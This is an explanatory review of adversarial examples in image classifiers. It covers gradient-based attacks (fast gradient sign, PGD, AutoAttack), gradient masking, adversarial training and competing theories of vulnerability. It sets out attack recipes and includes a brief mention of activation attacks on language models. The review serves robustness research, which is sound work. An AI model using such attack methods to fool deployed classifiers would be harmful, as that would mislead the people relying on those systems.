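# Competing causes of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks and how to compare their contributions

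## Adversarial examples and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although the correct answer stays the same. Typically, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers have known since 2013 that accurate deep networks fail in this way. They have attributed the failure to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the position of the boundaries between classes, brittle patterns in the training data, the training process, and the packing of many features into few dimensions. Comparing these explanations requires an agreed measure of the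 failure and a list of facts that a good explanation must fit.

### How an attack works

A classifier maps an input to a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. For images, the input $x$ is a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ has 3,072 values. For ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, $x$ typically has 150,528. During training, a loss function $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the correct label $y$, and an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. The main tool for this is the input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the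 algorithm used in ordinary training, computes this gradient with little computation.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which lets every pixel value move by up to eight levels on the 0–255 scale, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

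A toy classifier with four pixels and two classes shows how an attack works. It computes the score $s = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 - 1.45$ and outputs "cat" if the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.30) scores 0.35, so it is correctly classified as "cat". An L-infinity budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.05. Lowering $x_1$ and $x_3$ and raising $x_2$ and $x_4$ increases the loss, so the attacker changes each by the full 0.05 and gets (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.35). The score drops by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.40, to −0.05, and the output becomes "dog". The L2 length of this change is 0.10. Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.05, only this one changes the output.

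Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced this one-step recipe as the fast gradient sign method: add $\epsilon$ times the sign of each entry of the input gradient. For a linear classifier with two classes, the step is exactly the worst change within the budget. In a deep network the gradient itself changes as the input moves, so a single step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the permitted region:

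$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the budget with the nearest point inside it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked whether PGD tends to get stuck at poor solutions. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated, more damaging points might exist.

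Some attacks set no budget in advance and look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the original 2013 attack as a search for the image closest to $x$ in L2 distance that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class. This search gives a distance for each image, which an experimenter can use directly as a measure of vulnerability.

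### Why robust accuracy is an upper estimate

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images for which no change within the budget makes the network err. Because nobody can search every permitted change in 3,072 dimensions, researchers instead report the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, this is an upper bound on the true figure. When an attack fails on an image, there may be no adversarial example nearby, or the attack may have missed one.

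Measured robust accuracy can vary widely with the attack used. On a single CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% with the one-step attack, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a case where robust accuracy was 51.31% under fifty steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the standard test in the field. It combines refined versions of PGD with two different losses, the FAB attack, and Square Attack, which works without gradients (Wang, Li and colleagues, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024).

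Gradient masking causes a more serious error. A defence masks gradients when it makes the input gradient uninformative, so that gradient-based attacks fail even though the adversarial examples remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on a form of this effect. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), some defences mask gradients by including a step with no usable derivative, some by adding randomness to the network or the input, and some by running the network repeatedly on its own output until the gradient explodes or vanishes.

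According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one warning sign of gradient obfuscation is that an attack without access to the network's internals succeeds where an attack with full access fails. But such signs are not proof either way. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a popular list of five symptoms does not cover every case.

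RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, therefore records both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has obtained with an attack designed for the particular defence. One entry added a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its score was 71.28% under AutoAttack but later fell to 64.20%, partly because of adversarial examples made against the original network. Another defence's score fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Masking can also mislead tests of causes. If an experimenter removes a suspected cause and robust accuracy rises, the change may only have stopped the attack from working.

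### Adversarial training and current results

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images, averaged over the data. The strength of the inner attack matters a great deal. Networks trained against the one-step attack at a large budget learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Network size also matters. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

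On RobustBench, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% under attack. The top-ranked network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained partly on 300 million synthetic images and reaches 93.68% and 73.71%. An attack within the budget therefore succeeds on roughly one in five of the images that this network otherwise classifies correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly higher accuracies, 95.76% and 74.97%, for a network that is not on the leaderboard.

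*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best RobustBench entry for ImageNet scores 78.80% on unaltered images and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the entry uses an added component called MeanSparse, and an attack tailored to that component lowered its CIFAR-10 score from 75.28% to 73.10%. The highest ImageNet result comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images and reached 83.9% on unaltered images and 71.0% under attack. The ImageNet perturbation budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

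### The facts to explain

Nearly every network trained in the ordinary way is vulnerable, and so are much simpler models. Goodfellow and colleagues used one gradient step with a budget of 0.25 to raise the error rate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a deeper network. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions rather than to predict labels from a fixed list, also has adversarial examples. An explanation that applies only to one architecture, or only to deep networks, is therefore incomplete.

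To a person, the changes look like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell threes from sevens, with an error rate of 1.6%, and then computed the most damaging change, which raised the error to 99%. The pattern they added had no recognisable connection with the shape of either digit. Random noise, however, is much less effective as an attack. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the discoverers of the effect turned to optimisation because random sampling around an image was an inefficient way to find adversarial examples. Training on random noise also gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random changes of the same maximum size, the error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 91%, whereas adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. An explanation must account for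 why a few directions are so harmful when typical directions are nearly harmless.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made against one network also fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training images. But many fail to transfer, and how many depends on the pair of networks. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step PGD attacks made against it. Attacks made against an independently trained copy left it at 64.2%, and attacks made against a copy without adversarial training left it at 86.0%, just below its 87.3% on unaltered images. This partial transfer would be hard to explain if every adversarial example came from an accident of one network's training, or if every one came from something that all networks share.

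Adversarial training makes adversarial examples rarer but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and, where the architectures matched exactly, found average losses of 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points, depending on the dataset and perturbation budget. These comparisons relied on published scores, not controlled experiments, so differences in training recipe account for some of the gap. On MNIST, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

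### Four levels at which a cause can sit

Some proposed causes of adversarial vulnerability concern the training data and others the trained network.

| Level | What belongs to it | A proposed cause at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Task and data | Images, labels, number of dimensions, number of examples | Patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse |
| Training process | Loss, optimiser, architecture, length of training | A loss with no penalty for sensitivity to small changes |
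| Internal representation | Activations in the hidden layers | More features than dimensions, so that features interfere |
| Input-output function | The map from pixels to class probabilities | Nearly linear responses, so that many small changes add up |

Causes at different levels can be links in one chain. Suppose that a faint texture helps to separate cats from dogs in the training images. Ordinary training makes the network use this texture because doing so lowers the loss. A hidden layer with too few dimensions to represent every feature separately stores the texture along a direction that overlaps with other features, and the learned function then changes sharply when the texture changes slightly. If four research groups each broke a different link, by cleaning the data, changing the loss, widening the layer or smoothing the function, robust accuracy could rise in every case, and all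 four would have found a cause. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a shorter chain, in which engineers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, and the linear behaviour then makes the networks easy to attack.

Two proposals conflict when they give different answers about the same link in the causal chain, for instance about whether the pattern an attack exploits is in the data or is an irregularity of one trained network. They can also conflict over how much each link matters, which depends on how one calculates each link's share of responsibility.

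A sufficient cause produces vulnerability by itself in a stated setting, while a necessary cause is one without which vulnerability would not occur. The linear digit classifier is vulnerable even though it has no hidden layers, so nothing that happens in hidden layers can be necessary for vulnerability in general. But this does not establish how much hidden layers contribute in deep networks, and a cause that is sufficient in a small model may contribute little in a large one.

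Researchers have disagreed about the causes of adversarial vulnerability almost since its discovery. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013 and, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), suggested that adversarial examples are inputs that test sets rarely or never contain. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour was the primary cause. No consensus has formed since, and in 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still called the origins of the phenomenon "mysterious".

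## Linear behaviour in many dimensions

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear and because their inputs have so many dimensions. Early guesses had said nearly the opposite, blaming the complexity of deep networks on the grounds that a highly non-linear function could have small pockets of wrong answers next to almost every image.

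### How tiny changes add up

The argument starts from the claim that, near any input, a network's output changes almost in proportion to the change in the input. Networks behave this way because engineers favour nearly linear components. A common activation function (the operation a neuron applies to its summed input) is the ReLU, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is therefore exactly linear except where some neuron switches on or off. Networks with S-shaped activation functions could be much less linear, but engineers tune them so that their neurons operate mostly in the nearly straight middle of the S.

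The rest of the argument concerns sums. As in the four-pixel cat-and-dog classifier, the most damaging change to a linear classifier moves every input value by the full $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight $w_i$. The score then moves by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. An L-infinity budget limits each pixel separately, so it does not tighten as $n$ grows, while the total effect on the score can keep growing.

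Suppose a weight vector has length 1 and 3,072 entries of equal size, some positive and some negative, so that each has magnitude $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018. With a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, changing one pixel value moves the score by less than 0.0006. If all 3,072 changes move the score in the same direction, the total is about 1.74. If the attacker chooses the signs of the changes at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03. The aligned change is therefore $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55, times as effective as the random one, although both alter every pixel value by the same amount. This explains why random noise is harmless. For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, the ratio is about 388.

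Whether a change of 1.74 is large depends on how far the score starts from the boundary, taken here to be zero. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the pixels' contributions mostly cancel, and the score is typically about as large as the image's root-mean-square pixel value, which cannot exceed 1. The attack easily reverses the sign of such a score. But if all the weights are positive and the average pixel value is 0.5, the image scores about 28, and a change of 1.74 hardly matters. Much of the later dispute is about which of these two cases a trained network resembles.

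### The original evidence

The fast gradient sign method treats the network as if it were linear, so its success is evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues reported high error rates on MNIST and an error rate of 87.15% for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. However, the MNIST attacks used a budget of 0.25, about eight times 8/255. They show that a crude linear step is enough to fool the network when the budget is large, but they are weaker evidence about very small changes.

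In another test, they moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along the direction of the attack and recorded the network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes, which is hard to explain if errors occur only in isolated pockets. They also averaged the outputs of twelve separately trained networks and attacked them as a group, and the error rate was still 91.1%. Averaging should have reduced the error more if each network had failed for its own reasons.

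For contrast, they tested a radial basis function network, which is far from linear because its response fades with distance from a stored centre. It misclassified 55.4% of one-step adversarial examples, but its average confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test images. They called such networks "naturally immune" because their confidence is low when they are fooled, but the network's robust accuracy was still only 44.6%. They could not extend this resistance to deeper models. Among those they trained with quadratic units, every model nonlinear enough to resist attack fitted even its training data badly.

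The linear account also offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Any change to the input that points broadly along the gradient will raise the loss, so adversarial examples fill wide regions, and two networks with similar weights will share many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples against a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models erred, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network agreed with the deep network in only 54.3% of such cases. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour caused a significant share of the transfer, but not all of it.

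### How sensitivity grows with image size

Before training, the effect of an attack on a neuron grows with the square root of its number of inputs, rather than in direct proportion as the formula $\epsilon m n$ seems to predict. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) traces this to how engineers set the initial weights. They draw each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs the neuron receives, so that signals neither explode nor fade as they pass through the layers. A typical weight in a neuron with $d$ inputs therefore has size $1/\sqrt{d}$, and adding up the sizes of $d$ such weights gives $\sqrt{d}$.

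They then proved the same growth for deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. In a deep network, the effect of one pixel on the output is a sum over all the paths from that pixel through the layers. Wider and deeper networks have more paths, but the weights along each path are correspondingly smaller, and the two effects cancel exactly. The growth therefore depends on the number of input values and almost nothing else about the architecture.

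The proof assumes that weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs, as in He initialisation. It also assumes that weights in different layers are independent, that distinct weights of one neuron are uncorrelated, that each ReLU blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights, and that every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. A freshly initialised network meets these conditions, at least approximately, but a trained network does not. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry signals around layers. Starting with smaller weights is not a practical remedy, because the signal in a deep network would then die away and training would fail.

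To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels. They trained convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same, while the summed gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ and vulnerability rose with it. Copying pixels adds no information, so a network could in principle average the copies and be no easier to attack than before. The extra vulnerability therefore came from the networks, not the task. Adversarial training weakened and eventually removed the dependence on image size, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat.

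The attacks in this experiment changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. In a companion experiment with a budget of 0.5%, networks trained by many different methods fell nearly on a single curve relating average gradient size to vulnerability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concluded that large gradients seem to be the primary cause of adversarial examples. But when the budget is this small, having a large gradient is almost the same thing as being vulnerable. The result places the failure in the input-output function but does not explain why training produces gradients of that size.

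### Networks that have learned nothing

Several theorems estimate how far an input $x$ must move in L2 distance to change its predicted class in a network whose weights are still random. The network has a single output, whose sign gives the class. The required distance is roughly $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $\|x\|$ is the L2 length of the input and $d$ is its number of dimensions. This is 1.8% of the image's length for an input of CIFAR-10 size and about 0.26% for one of ImageNet size, ignoring constants that the theorems do not specify.

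The linear case explains this distance. If a weight vector of length 1 points in a random direction, the score of $x$ is typically about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, and moving $x$ that far along the weight vector brings the score to zero. Proving that a deep network behaves similarly is harder.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They showed that enough neurons stay active around an input $x$ to keep the gradient above a fixed size. Because the output at $x$ is small, an attacker who follows the gradient soon changes its sign. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the narrowing condition by proving that the gradient barely changes within a fairly large ball around $x$. The network is therefore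 nearly linear in that ball, as Goodfellow and colleagues had supposed.

*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) allows layers of any width and a broad class of activation functions. Its proof also requires less linearity, since the network must be nearly linear only along the gradient direction and can curve by any amount in other directions.

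Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for these networks, but the proof gives no way to find them, and the guaranteed distance shrinks with the number of channels (the values stored at each position) instead of the total number of input values. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) reduced the distance to the level known for fully connected networks, provided that most input values are not close to zero. No general result could do much better, since even a random linear classifier requires a change of about this size.

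| Result | Random networks covered | Distance as a fraction of the input's length | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected ReLU, each layer much narrower than the last | About $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors | Many small gradient steps |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected ReLU, fixed depth, no layer exponentially wider than another | At most $c\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/d}$, with probability $1-\delta$ | One gradient step |
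| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, fixed depth, any width, most activation functions | About $s/\sqrt{d}$, where $s$ may grow arbitrarily slowly with $d$ | One gradient step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activation functions | About $1/\sqrt{d}$, with probability at least 0.95 | One gradient step |

In the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, the constant $c$ grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that a random network with at least $d^3$ layers gives almost the same output for every input and so has no adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10, that is about 29 billion layers. The convolutional theorem of Daniely and Mehalel covers smooth approximations to the ReLU but not the ReLU itself. It also requires the number of input channels to grow with the image, whereas a colour photograph has three channels at any resolution.

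### What vulnerability before training implies

A random network is untrained, so its sensitivity to small changes cannot come from brittle patterns in a dataset, mistakes in the labels or which solution an optimiser reached. The result of Daniely and Schacham holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which some other classifier would be robust, and so differs from proofs that limit the robustness of every classifier. Many dimensions, random weights and moderate depth are together sufficient to cause this sensitivity, without data or learned features.

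However, a random network is not an accurate model of a trained one. It has no correct answers, so "adversarial example" in these theorems means only a perturbed input whose output has the opposite sign from the original's. The theorems also depend on the scores being small, but training is meant to move the scores of real images away from the boundary. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour of random ones.

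Some evidence suggests that they partly do. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with images scaled to an L2 length of 28. Their theory predicts that moving an image by around 1 unit, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to flip a random network's output. For the trained networks, they used gradient descent to find adversarial examples within a few units of most images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed that, during training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and that this gap widened as $\sqrt{d}$. They suggested that away from its training points a network may fall back towards the gradients it had at initialisation. A proof by Vardi and colleagues, which Montanari and Wu cite, covers trained two-layer networks, but only when there are at most $\sqrt{d}$ training examples, which is 55 for images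 of CIFAR-10 size.

Other evidence also counts against the idea that networks simply inherit their vulnerability from initialisation. Adversarially trained networks begin with random weights too, yet the best of them reach a robust accuracy above 70% on CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that pooling layers which average neighbouring values should make an untrained network less sensitive. After training, networks with these layers were more robust than others, but less so than predicted, because training had increased their gradients, the quantity the theorem describes, to about ten times their initial size.

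Transfer is even harder to explain from random weights alone. Montanari and Wu calculated that the gradient of a random two-layer network is almost pure noise, determined by that network's own weights. Two independently drawn networks would therefore have gradients nearly at right angles, and a small change that flips one network's output should have little effect on the other's. Trained networks often fail on the same examples, so they must have acquired something in common. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the similar functions that networks learn from similar data, so their linear account also depends on the data to explain transfer.

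### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made the most direct case that linearity is not a sufficient cause. They first objected that a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change, but also has more pixels contributing to its own score. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score and the change an attacker can make to it both grow in proportion to $n$, so their ratio stays constant.

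One test of whether extra dimensions make linear classifiers easier to attack used two classifiers that separate threes from sevens, one at 28 by 28 pixels and the other at 200 by 200. Both misclassified 2.7% of ordinary digits. Fooling them on 99% of the test images took L2 changes of 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the classifier with fifty times as many dimensions was no easier to attack.

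This seems to contradict the experiment with enlarged CIFAR-10 images, but the two studies used different classifiers. A linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights spreads them smoothly over neighbouring pixels, so the score of a digit grows along with the effect of the attack. The deep networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues probably kept more of their initial, unaligned weights. If so, dimension increases vulnerability only when the weights are not aligned with the large-scale content of the images.

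Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on these images learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half mid-grey, and a person would then agree that the image lies between the classes. A budget of 8/255 covers about a sixteenth of that distance. This classifier is a counterexample to a literal reading of Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples", because it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

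Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection concerns what the attacks look like. Goodfellow and colleagues saw no connection between their most damaging pattern and the shapes of threes and sevens, but Tanay and Griffin thought it looked like the average three minus the average seven. They added that the changes needed to fool linear digit classifiers are plainly visible, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs are faint and resemble fine-grained noise. They compared these by eye, without measuring them. If the comparison is right, the ease of fooling a linear digit classifier is poor evidence about deep networks. Tanay and Griffin instead explained the vulnerability by proposing that boundaries tilt until they lie close to the data.

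Defenders of the linear account can drop the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability and still keep most of the explanation. In the black-and-white problem, the classifier's weights match a difference between the classes that is very large in every pixel. Photographs of cats and dogs have no such difference, and a classifier that relies on many faint cues will have smaller margins relative to the attack. The random-network theorems prove an extreme version of this claim, since random weights match nothing in the image. The linear account does not explain why a trained network's weights should be badly matched to its images. Superposition, in which features overlap inside a layer, is one later attempt to explain this.

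A different criticism is that the degree of linearity does not track robustness. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that some adversarial examples violate the local linearity of the classifier, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The evidence for the second point comes from the study of defences that masked their gradients, so it may show only that the wrong kind of curvature gives no protection. A small experiment in Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) also suggests that linearity does not track robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Durgule measured how steadily the gradient kept its direction from one PGD step to the next, and found similar values for adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracies.

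Dimension might also matter without linearity. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attacked language models by changing their internal activations instead of their input text. The number of output tokens (words or word fragments) that an attacker could dictate grew in proportion to the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controlled. Fort took this as support for the idea that attacks succeed because the input space has far more dimensions than the output space. This argument depends on how much an attacker can control relative to how much output must be fixed, and it does not require the model to respond linearly. It therefore supports the role of dimension in Goodfellow and colleagues' account more than the role of linearity.

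## Geometric limits that apply to every classifier

Some theorems, most from 2018, apply to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training, and not just to random networks. They derive vulnerability from the distribution of the data and, in most cases, from the fact that the classifier makes some mistakes. If such limits accounted for most observed vulnerability, better training could do little to reduce it, and the other proposed causes would hardly matter.

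### How a small set can be close to everything

Some high-dimensional distributions have a property called concentration of measure, which means that any set of non-negligible probability lies close to almost every point. For example, the northern half of a sphere of radius 1, together with all points within 0.1 of it along the surface, makes up 55% of the surface in three dimensions and all but about one part in 70 million in 3,072 dimensions. The squared coordinates of a point on the sphere must add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, where $n$ is the number of dimensions. When $n$ is large, almost every point is therefore near the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north.

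Suppose that a classifier's errors cover 1% of the sphere. By a result called an isoperimetric inequality, the errors are farthest from the other points on average when they form a round cap at a pole. But in high dimensions even this cap extends nearly to the equator, since its edge is only $2.33/\sqrt{n}$ above it, or 0.042 when $n$ is 3,072. Almost every correctly classified point is therefore close to an error, however the errors are arranged. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier except the size of its error set.

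### What each theorem assumes about the data

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a dataset whose inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The task is to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. For networks with three architectures, the average distance was close to the maximum possible for their error rates. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack that stayed on the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

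The theorem depends on the classifier making some mistakes. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a network of quadratic units on 50 million points, it separated the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that comes close to this with a modest amount of data. The method links any two points closer than a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$. Random points on the inner sphere are nearly always about $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the method links them, while points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart and stay isolated. The geometry of this dataset explains why a few errors lead to widespread vulnerability, but not why a network makes those errors.

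Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the result to any concentrated distribution. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than $b$ from a set holding at least half the probability. If a classifier's error rate is above $\alpha(b)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $b$ of an error. To see why, suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther than $b$ from every error. The errors would then all lie farther than $b$ from a set holding at least half the probability, so the error rate could be at most $\alpha(b)$, which contradicts the assumption. Applying the definition again with a little more distance extends the conclusion from half of the inputs to nearly all.

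Spheres, Gaussian distributions and uniformly filled cubes are all concentrated in this sense. For them, the distance needed shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ relative to the size of a typical input, and it hardly depends on accuracy. On a sphere or in a Gaussian distribution, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance by a factor of only about 1.6. Distributions with independent coordinates are also concentrated if distance means the number of changed values. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were independent, changing at most 128 of them could turn at least half of all images into ones that a classifier with a 1% error rate gets wrong. Rotations are concentrated too. Daniely's *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* uses this property, but the randomness there is in the network's weights, not in the images.

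Real pixels are far from independent. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, therefore allowed any distribution on the cube of possible images, provided that its density is bounded. Let $U$ be the highest density of a class, relative to a uniform distribution. For any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, a random image of that class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance $\epsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

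$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

If a class fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. The cube's diagonal has length 55 in 3,072 dimensions. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the class becomes more compact. If the class fills only a smaller cube with sides half as long, $U$ is $2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 18.4. The usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows an L2 length of at most 1.74. Natural images probably occupy a much smaller part of the cube than this. If they lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, $U$ is infinite and the theorem does not apply directly, although a version of it holds if a little noise is added to each image.

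The theorem is even weaker for L-infinity budgets on the cube. The formula stays the same, but no pixel can change by more than 1, so the guarantee is trivial when $U$ is large. A better proof could not strengthen the theorem much, because some sets on the cube grow almost as slowly as the formula allows.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether dimension itself lowers the limit. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b$ by $b$ block of copies, and proved that the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of $b$, as does the image's L2 norm. But ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the larger digits. The extra vulnerability therefore came from training, which agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially trained networks tolerated roughly twice the change each time the image's width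 doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifiers.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a random Gaussian vector of $d$ numbers into an image. The Gaussian vectors are concentrated, so most of them lie close to a vector whose image gets a different label. Because the generator is smooth, the two images are also close. If moving the vector by one unit changes the image by at most $L$, and no class contains more than half of the images, then a change of length $2L$ fools any classifier on more than 80% of images. For comparison, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$ if the generator is scaled so that images are as long as their vectors.

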